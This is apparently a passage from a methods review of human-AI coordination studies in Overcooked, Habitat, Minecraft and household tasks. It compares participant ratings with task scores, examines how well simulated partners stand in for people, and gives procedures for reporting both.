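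The study's comparison with a human expert is weaker than its comparison of agents, because only eight people also played with the expert. If one of the eight had scored two points higher, the expert's average would have risen by 0.25, more than half of the best agent's lead of 0.43. The paper's chart also shows the average for people playing alone, and other Overcooked studies would benefit from including this.

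In the COLE study, 130 valid participants tested agents on the COLE platform, a website for playing Overcooked with AI partners. Researchers can load their own agents into the platform and change the questionnaire, and Biswas and colleagues built their own study partly on this work. According to the paper's summary, participants preferred the COLE agents on various subjective measures. The summary also reports better game scores, but these came from play with unfamiliar AI agents and a model of human players, not with people.

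In the scores from people in the study by Biswas and colleagues, COLE's agents had the highest average in Counter Circuit and the second-highest in Forced Coordination. These results, from a different laboratory, support the claim that COLE works well with people, although the paper gives no significance tests for the differences.

### A partner that people liked more but scored less with

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found that scores and ratings conflicted. Their agent, CEC, trained only with copies of itself, in a vast number of randomly generated kitchens that excluded the standard ones. A second version, CEC-Finetune, had some extra practice in the test kitchen. The rival agents, which included Fictitious Co-Play, plain self-play and E3T, had trained only in the test kitchen. E3T practises with a partly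 random partner and learns to predict what its partner will do.

Eighty people took part through Prolific, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. They played 200-step rounds with the agents in random order and answered Likert items after each round. Each round used a newly chosen trained copy of the agent.

E3T had the highest success in the game. The two versions of CEC came next, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play and self-play, and CEC's lead over Fictitious Co-Play was significant (p < .001). But participants rated the CEC agents highest. CEC-Finetune's average rating over seven questions was significantly higher than E3T's (p < .01). Participants found CEC the most adaptable, most consistent and least frustrating partner.

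CEC also had the fewest collisions with participants in the log, which supports part of this impression. Jha and colleagues observed that it was good at getting out of people's way, even if this sometimes lowered the score. They also suggest that an agent that adapts to a participant with a poor strategy will score lower than one that pursues points regardless. If so, E3T's higher score came partly from participants having to work around it. But they did not test this explanation directly, for instance by counting how often participants changed course because of each agent.

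The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Jha and colleagues report a test for CEC's lead over Fictitious Co-Play but not for E3T's lead over CEC, so chance could explain some of E3T's lead. They take a Cronbach's alpha of about .87 as strong support for using the ratings alongside the scores. The alpha shows that the answers were consistent, but the collision count is better support because it does not depend on what participants thought of the agents.

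### What to do when ratings and scores disagree

Task scores deserve more trust than participants' ratings if the task has a clear result that matters to the user. Participants rarely know how long the task would have taken without the assistant, so they can easily overestimate how much time it saved. They may also give high ratings because they are polite or impressed by something new, or because they are generous about a half-finished job, as in the dressing study.

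Ratings deserve more trust when the task record leaves out something the user cares about. A participant who prefers making tomato soup but ends up making onion soup may get an excellent score and still be annoyed. Only the participant can say whether a robot's approach was frightening or whether its help was worth the attention it required. People will also stop using an assistant they dislike if they can, and then they lose any time or effort it could have saved them.

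If the two disagree, the researcher can work through these steps:

1. **Check that both differences are real.** Calculate an interval for the difference in scores and another for the difference in ratings, using one average per participant and assistant. A clear difference in ratings and an uncertain difference in scores are not yet a contradiction.

2. **Look for a fault in the score.** The kitchen may be so easy that all the assistants come close to the maximum. The participant may have done most of the work, or the score may give no credit for what the participant wanted.

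3. **Look for a fault in the ratings.** Compare the answers to positive and negative items, and check whether ratings depend on which assistant people met first. If they saw the score before answering, the ratings are not an independent check.

4. **Compare the two within each person.** In a within-subjects study, see whether the participants who scored higher with one assistant also preferred it. If beginners preferred one and experienced players scored higher with the other, an average over both groups would hide the reason.

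5. **Watch the episodes with the largest conflict.** Choose them by a fixed rule, such as the ten with the highest ratings relative to their scores and the ten with the lowest. Someone who does not know which assistant is playing should note every wait, blocked path and correction.

6. **Keep the main measure from the plan.** Report the other one next to it, even if it makes the assistant look worse. An explanation found in the recordings is a hypothesis for the next study.

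In the next study, participants could try both assistants and work alone, then pick one of the three for a final round with a bonus that depends on the score. Half of them could see their average score in each condition before choosing. If most of this half still chose the lower-scoring assistant, they would be giving up money for a partner they liked better, which is stronger evidence of preference than a rating of 6 on a seven-point scale. If most of them chose the higher-scoring assistant while most of the other half chose the lower-scoring one, the other half probably misjudged which assistant earned more.

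## Checking scores from simulated partners against scores from people

Simulated partners allow far more tests than a lab could run with people. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight simulated builders and tested every assistant with all eight, for 100 episodes per pairing. People building alone needed about 20 minutes to finish most of a house. At that length, the 6,400 episodes would have taken participants more than 2,000 hours. Whether the results apply to people depends on how the researchers built the simulated partners and how well those partners match real players.

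### How researchers build a stand-in

For each Overcooked kitchen, Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 usable recordings of two people playing together. They split the recordings at random into two groups and trained an imitation model on each. The assistant practised with the first model and met the second, which they called the human proxy, only in testing. This makes the test fairer because the assistant could not learn the proxy's quirks during practice.

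They trained five versions of each model and picked one of each by hand, so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the practice model. They reasoned that an imitation usually plays a little worse than the person it imitates, so the proxy, which stands in for the person in the test, should be the better player.

An experiment with a planning agent shows how much the choice of test partner matters. The planner searched for the best sequence of actions, given a prediction of what its partner would do. It did well when it had an exact model of its test partner, but much worse when it used the model built from the other group of recordings, although both models imitated people in the same kitchen. Part of the drop occurred because both players always took their most likely action, so they could repeat the same moves until the end of the game. Still, the planner would have looked excellent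 if it had been tested only with the partner model it used for planning.

A held-out proxy is only partly independent of the practice model, though, because both imitate players from the same pool and use the same method and the same 64-number summary of the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues accept that the practice model is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. A good score with such a proxy may therefore not carry over to people, although a bad one is a clear warning.

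Puig and colleagues tested robots in Habitat with ten simulated partners that had different habits and were made without recordings of people. Six had each learned to move objects alongside a robot, which the researchers then discarded. The other four followed scripts: one moved both objects, two moved one object each, and one stood still. Each robot in the comparison had trained with about a third of the ten. A varied group like this can reveal a robot that works with only one kind of partner. But the ten habits may not be common among people, and the average gives the partner that stands still as much weight as the one that does the whole task.

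### Acting like a person and working at a person's pace

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their eight simulated builders more thoroughly than the other studies tested their proxies. They trained two only to finish houses, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. They cloned three others from recordings of people building alone, with a human helper, or both. The last three used a method called piKL to combine each cloned model with a planner. The planner searches for actions that make progress on the house, and the cloned model steers it towards actions a person would be likely to take.

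The recordings covered 18 episodes with five people. To see how well a model predicted what these people did, the researchers calculated its cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log p(aₜ)

N is the number of recorded actions, and p(aₜ) is the probability the model assigned to the action the person took at step t. Lower values are better. Assuming natural logarithms, a value of 1.89 means the model typically assigned the person's action a probability of about 15%. That is good in a game with over 20,000 possible actions, even though most are invalid at any given moment.

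The next table compares these predictions with the builders' speed. The first two columns of numbers give the cross-entropy for people building alone and with a helper. The other columns give the share of the house that each builder completed alone.

| Builder | Alone | With helper | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
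| Cloned, solo recordings | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, recordings with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Cloned plus planning, solo recordings | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| Cloned plus planning, recordings with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| Cloned plus planning, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
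| People | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

After ten minutes, the PPO builder had almost finished the house, while people had completed 80%. But it predicted people's actions poorly, typically giving the action a person actually took a probability of about one in 200,000. The cloned model trained on all the recordings predicted people best but had completed only 41% of the house in the same time. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that its small errors accumulate. After one odd move, the half-built house no longer resembles any in the recordings, so the model's next move is more likely to be odd too. Adding planning to the cloned model raised its completion to 75% and made its predictions only slightly worse.

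This close match in speed is weaker evidence because the researchers partly tuned the builder to achieve it. A setting in piKL controls how closely the planner follows the cloned model. They chose 30 because the builder then predicted people's actions well and worked at close to their pace. Comparing pace at a single moment can also favour the wrong proxy. At the ten-minute mark, a setting of 10 matched people even more closely, with 82% of the house complete. But that builder had completed 39% after three minutes, compared with 25% for people, and it was worse at predicting their actions.

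Measuring pace alone can also miss a poor imitation. When the researchers removed the cloned model's own last action from its input, it still completed 44% of the house in ten minutes. But its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.40, which means the probability it typically assigned to a person's action fell from about 15% to 9%.

Another weakness of the builder that Laidlaw and colleagues chose is that it predicted people less well when they built with a helper (2.20) than when they built alone (1.98). A proxy partner for an assistant mainly needs to predict people who are working with a helper. The plain cloned model predicted them better (1.99) but was far too slow, and none of the eight models was best on both counts.

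The choice of builder also matters for training. In tests with all eight builders, assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst overall, and those trained with the cloned-plus-planning builders did best. Six of the eight builders learned from the same five people, so doing well with all eight is limited evidence about other players.

### Is the level, the difference or the order right?

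Suppose two assistants score 100 and 80 points with a simulated partner. If they score 70 and 50 with people, the simulation overestimated both scores but got the difference right. If they score 90 and 85, it exaggerated the difference but got the order right. If they score 75 and 85, it got even the order wrong. Picking the better assistant requires only the right order. Deciding whether an improvement is worthwhile also requires the right difference, and promising users a particular result requires the right scores.

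In the Overcooked study, the agents ranked in the same order on average with people as with the proxy, but the agent that had practised with the imitation model had a smaller lead with people. The paper shows both sets of scores only in charts, and for slightly different agents, so the scores cannot be compared exactly.

The order was also less reliable in some kitchens. With people, the agent was only about as good as its best rival in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. These were also the two kitchens where the imitation models, paired with copies of themselves, scored well below an average person. In the other three, most of the models scored about as well as people. Carroll and colleagues could therefore have predicted where the agent would lose its advantage by comparing the imitation models' scores with those of the recorded players, without recruiting anyone new. This check takes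 little extra work, but five kitchens are too few to establish a rule.

The Habitat study gives numbers for both simulated partners and people. In each pair below, the first number is for Learn-Single and the second is for Plan-Pop3.

| Measure | With ten simulated partners | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% and 72% | 100% and 100% |
| Relative efficiency | 106% and 102% | 134% and 123% |
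| Share of objects moved by the robot | 0.45 and 0.53 | 0.36 and 0.44 |
| Share of episodes with a collision | 0.25 and 0.17 | 0.12 and 0.13 |

Scores with simulated partners differed from scores with people on every measure. The two robots differed by 21 points on success with simulated partners, but this difference disappeared with people. Simulated partners overestimated each robot's share of the work by 0.09, so the difference between the robots, 0.08, exactly matched the difference with people. This was the best match in the study, and the difference with people was clear.

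Puig and colleagues also point out that the two robots ranked in the same order on efficiency with people as in simulation. This is true of the averages, but in simulation Learn-Single scored 106% ± 34 and Plan-Pop3 scored 102% ± 15, so Learn-Single's lead there is almost meaningless. The ± 34 mostly reflects how much Learn-Single's efficiency varied from partner to partner. Its lead with people was not quite significant either. Two uncertain leads in the same direction are weak support for using simulated partners as proxies for people. The order on collisions was reversed, though the difference with people was far too small to interpret.

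If a study compares only two assistants, their ranking with people will match their ranking with a simulated partner half the time by chance. The chance of a full match is one in six with three assistants and one in 24 with four. The household studies Watch-And-Help and NOPA are therefore somewhat better evidence, because in each, three assistants ranked in the same order with people as with a simulated partner. Puig and colleagues trained six kinds of robot for Habitat but tested only two with people. Testing two or three more would have made the check much stronger.

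In Minecraft, the simulated builder needed 245 actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which is 27% fewer. The pair also completed slightly more of the house, 93% instead of 90%, so the builder needed about 29% fewer actions per finished part. People also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero, but without a figure for their average reduction, it is unclear whether 27% was too high or too low.

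The 27% may well be too high, because AssistanceZero was tested with the same builder it had trained with. An earlier version, trained and tested with a purely cloned builder, saved 21% of that builder's actions (158 instead of 200), so the size of the benefit depended on the builder even in simulation. The assistants ranked in the same order with people as in simulation. The imitation-trained assistant saved the simulated builder less than 2% of its actions, and participants found it useless. The difference between the assistants was so large that almost any reasonable proxy would have shown it.

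In PARTNR, Chang and colleagues used a language model as the simulated partner. The table compares its results with people's results on the same validation tasks.

| Who did the tasks | Language model as the person: success | Steps | Real person: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73% | 2,519 | 93% | 3,047 |
| With the robot guided by the larger model | 73% | 3,295 | 91% | 4,268 |
| With the robot guided by the smaller model | 70% | 3,229 | 92% | 3,443 |

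The simulation correctly predicted that the robots would slow their partner down on these tasks. Simulated partners needed about 1.3 times as many steps with either robot as they did alone, while people needed 1.4 times as many with the larger model and 1.1 times as many with the smaller one. The two robots differed by 66 steps in simulation, well within the uncertainty of the averages, but by 824 steps with people. A researcher relying on the simulation would have concluded that the choice of model hardly affected speed, and might have picked the larger one for its slightly higher success rate.

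The simulation also overestimated the robots' share of the work, at about 60% instead of the 16% or 26% seen with people. The robots probably had more time to contribute because the simulated partner replied slowly.

### Why the scores differ

Unlike most simulated partners, people adapt to the robot they work with, which explains the Habitat success rates well. If a simulated partner goes for the same object as Learn-Single, neither moves the other object, whereas a person would fetch it. Because people can do the whole task alone, they will succeed with almost any robot that doesn't block them, so the success rate can't distinguish a good robot from a bad one.

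The partner that stands still accounts for only a small part of the gap. Even if Learn-Single failed every time with that partner, leaving it out would only raise the average from 51% to 57%. It would be more informative to observe how participants divide the work and weight each simulated partner by how often people behave like it.

In Overcooked, people's adaptation could plausibly explain the smaller lead, but Carroll and colleagues offer this as a guess. A researcher could test it by comparing scores across the quarters of each game. If people learn to work around an inflexible agent, its score should rise faster during the game than that of an agent that requires no such learning. This difference should not appear when the partner is a proxy that cannot learn.

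Adaptation explains much less of the PARTNR gap in success. People succeeded 18 to 22 percentage points more often than the language model when working with a robot, but they were already 20 points ahead when working alone. They were better at the tasks, and they could also try each one up to three times. Chang and colleagues say teams with people did well because people could adapt to the robot's mistakes, but the solo results suggest that this was not the main reason.

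Proxies can also get stuck. Carroll's imitation models sometimes repeated an action forever, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a model act at random if it had been in the same position for three steps. They believe the rule did not otherwise change its behaviour much, but it could still affect the comparison. When a self-play agent blocks the way in Coordination Ring, a person can step aside at once, while the proxy stays stuck until the rule takes effect and a random move happens to clear the way. This would lower the self-play agents' scores more than those of an agent that gives way itself, and exaggerate the difference between them. Repeating the simulation with the rule set to two steps and to five would show how much the results depend on it.

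Another possible cause is that Carroll and colleagues had removed the weakest games before training the proxies. In Counter Circuit, they dropped recordings with fewer than 180 points in about 1,200 steps. Filtering could make the proxy a better player than the average participant. But in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitation models were clearly worse than an average person despite the filter, so copying errors must have had a larger effect than the filter there. In the other three kitchens, the two effects may have partly cancelled out. A proxy with the right average score can therefore still misrepresent how skilled people are and what mistakes they make. Training a second proxy on the unfiltered games would show what the filter changed.

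Finally, people and programs often see different things. Habitat's simulated partners know exactly where everything is, while participants have to follow markers and steer around furniture. This makes the task harder for people, so it cannot explain why they succeeded more often, but it may explain why the robots saved them more steps. Suppose two objects have to be moved and the robot needs 700 steps to move one. A simulated partner that needs 500 steps per object would take 1,000 steps alone and 700 with the robot, a relative efficiency of 143%. A person who needs 700 steps per object would take 1,400 alone and 700 with the robot, a relative efficiency of 200%. The robot performs equally well in both cases, but it saves the slower partner more steps. Slowing the simulated partner to the pace of people working alone would remove this difference.

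### The case for proxies

Simulation is still useful. Participants are expensive, and no two groups of them are the same, so a laboratory that repeats a study with new people cannot be sure whether a different result comes from the assistant or the participants. A simulated partner can play the same game with every assistant, even years later. Boredom, nausea and dropouts also don't affect its results.

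*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of test partner that researchers use for zero-shot coordination. The next table gives some of its ratings. "Unfamiliar" means the partners differ from those the assistant practised with.

| Test partner | Cost | Repeatable | Unfamiliar | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | High | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models cloned from people | Medium | Yes | Yes | No |
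| Scripted specialists | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents trained by self-play | Low | Yes | No | No |
| Agents that act at random | Low | Yes | Yes | No |
| ZSC-Eval's partners | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the researchers' rating of their own method, ZSC-Eval, which creates partners in four steps. It first trains partners with different preferences by giving them hidden rewards for certain events, much as Yu and colleagues did for HSP. ZSC-Eval limits the size of these rewards and how many events can earn one, and it adds the game's normal points so that partners have no reason to sabotage the game. The researchers also train a "best response" for each partner, which is an agent that specialises in working with that partner alone.

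The second step is to choose a varied subset of partners. ZSC-Eval compares the partners' best responses instead of the partners themselves, because two partners can behave differently but need the same help. For example, one might leave dishes on the left counter and the other on the right, while both rely on the assistant for all the cooking. ZSC-Eval counts the events in each best response's games, calculates how similar these counts are, and looks for the subset whose similarity matrix has the largest determinant.

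With two partners, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and c in the other two places, where c is the similarity between the two best responses after each one's list of counts is scaled to length 1. Its determinant is 1 − c². This is largest, at 1, when the best responses have nothing in common (c = 0), and falls to 0 when they are identical (c = 1), in which case the second partner adds nothing to the test.

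The third step adds weaker players, which are copies of the chosen partners saved earlier in training, when they and their best responses scored about half as much. The last step compares the assistant's score with each partner to the best response's score with that partner. This makes scores with strong and weak partners easier to combine, because 60 points with a beginner may be close to the best any assistant could achieve, while 100 points with an expert may be only half of what was possible.

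Wang and colleagues report that their results in Overcooked were consistent with an experiment with people. This supports using the toolkit for a first ranking of assistants, but not using its scores to forecast what people will achieve. The simulated partners all learned by trial and error to maximise a reward, as did the PPO builder in Minecraft, which was the worst of the eight at predicting people. The partners cover many preferences, but they do not misread the screen, forget which key picks up an onion or change their minds halfway through a game.

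Public proxies also stop being unfamiliar partners if developers train their assistants with them, deliberately or not. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a 2025 benchmark for the cooperative card game Hanabi, therefore keeps its proxies on a server, where developers can test an agent with them but cannot download them. A laboratory can take the same precaution by having one person keep the test proxies and run the final evaluation.

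The easiest check is to pair agents from separate training runs, as Gessler and colleagues did. They call this an effective proxy for performance with new partners, reasoning that agents that fail with one another are unlikely to do better with people. But agents that do well with one another may still do poorly with people. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Gessler's self-play agents averaged 278 points both with their own copies and with one another, which suggests there was no coordination problem. In the same kitchen, however, Carroll's self-play agent waited at one pot while participants filled the other. The two studies' agents were trained differently, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but pairing agents with one another cannot reveal a habit they all share.

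### Language models as stand-in players

Language models can seem attractive as simulated partners because they can follow written instructions and need no recordings of people playing the game, but PARTNR shows why their results should be checked against results from people. Two people working together needed about 22% fewer steps than one person. Two language models, one playing the person and the other guiding the robot, needed about 31% more steps than one model alone. A researcher who relied on the models would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether a second helper speeds up housework.

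The share of actions that contributed nothing to the task rose by 300% when a language model worked with a robot instead of alone, but only slightly when a person did. The language model often repeated work that the robot had already done, so an assistant developed with it might learn to handle a problem that rarely arises with people.

Current models are much more capable, which should make them better at household tasks but not necessarily better stand-ins for people. In Minecraft, the most skilled simulated builders were the least like people. A very capable language model might remember the position of every cup and never walk into the wrong room. An assistant that helps people who forget where things are and walk into the wrong room could look useless when tested with that model.

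CollabBench gives language models different personalities, which makes the simulated players more varied, but a model told to be impatient may act out a stereotype of impatience that few real players would recognise. The checks that Laidlaw and colleagues used for their builders would work here too. The researcher can give the language model the same tasks as people working alone and compare their progress at several points. The researcher can also show the model recorded situations and measure how often it chooses the action the person took. Both checks should use people who did not supply examples for the model's instructions.

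### How to report both scores

A study that uses proxies and participants can follow this procedure:

1. Divide the human recordings by person before training anything. Use one group to build practice partners and the other to build the test proxy, so that nobody's habits appear in both.

2. Check the proxy before it meets any assistant. Compare its progress alone with that of people at three or more points, and report how well it predicts people's actions both alone and with a helper. State how often it gets stuck and what rule frees it.

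3. Choose at least four assistants that cover the whole range of simulated scores, including one that did badly. If only the two best go on to the human study, they may be too similar for anyone to tell whether the proxy ranked them correctly.

4. Test the same trained copies with the proxy and with people. Use the same tasks, time limit and rules for retries and unfinished episodes, and include a solo condition for both.

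5. Report each assistant's average with the proxy and with people, next to each other and with intervals. Add the scores for each type of proxy if there are several, because an average can hide a partner with whom the assistant always fails.

6. Calculate how much the proxy exaggerated the difference between each pair of assistants, and give an interval for that as well.

For step 6, let s_A and s_B be the two assistants' average scores with the proxy, and h_A and h_B their averages with people. The exaggeration and its standard error are:

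D = (s_A − s_B) − (h_A − h_B)

SE(D) = √(SE_s² + SE_h²)

SE_s is the standard error of the difference with the proxy, and SE_h is that of the difference with people. In an invented Overcooked study, these are 3 and 6 points, which gives 6.7 for D. The results could look like this:

| Partner | New assistant | Rival | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 130 | 100 | 30 (24 to 36) |
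| People | 112 | 100 | 12 (0.2 to 24) |
| Proxy minus people | 18 | 0 | 18 (5 to 31) |

The simulated partner accurately predicted the rival assistant's score with people and ranked the two assistants correctly, but it exaggerated the new assistant's lead by between 5 and 31 points. Running more simulated games would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human participants. If the interval for the lead with people had run from −2 to 26, it would have included zero, so the ranking would still be unconfirmed, however clear the lead was with the simulated partner.
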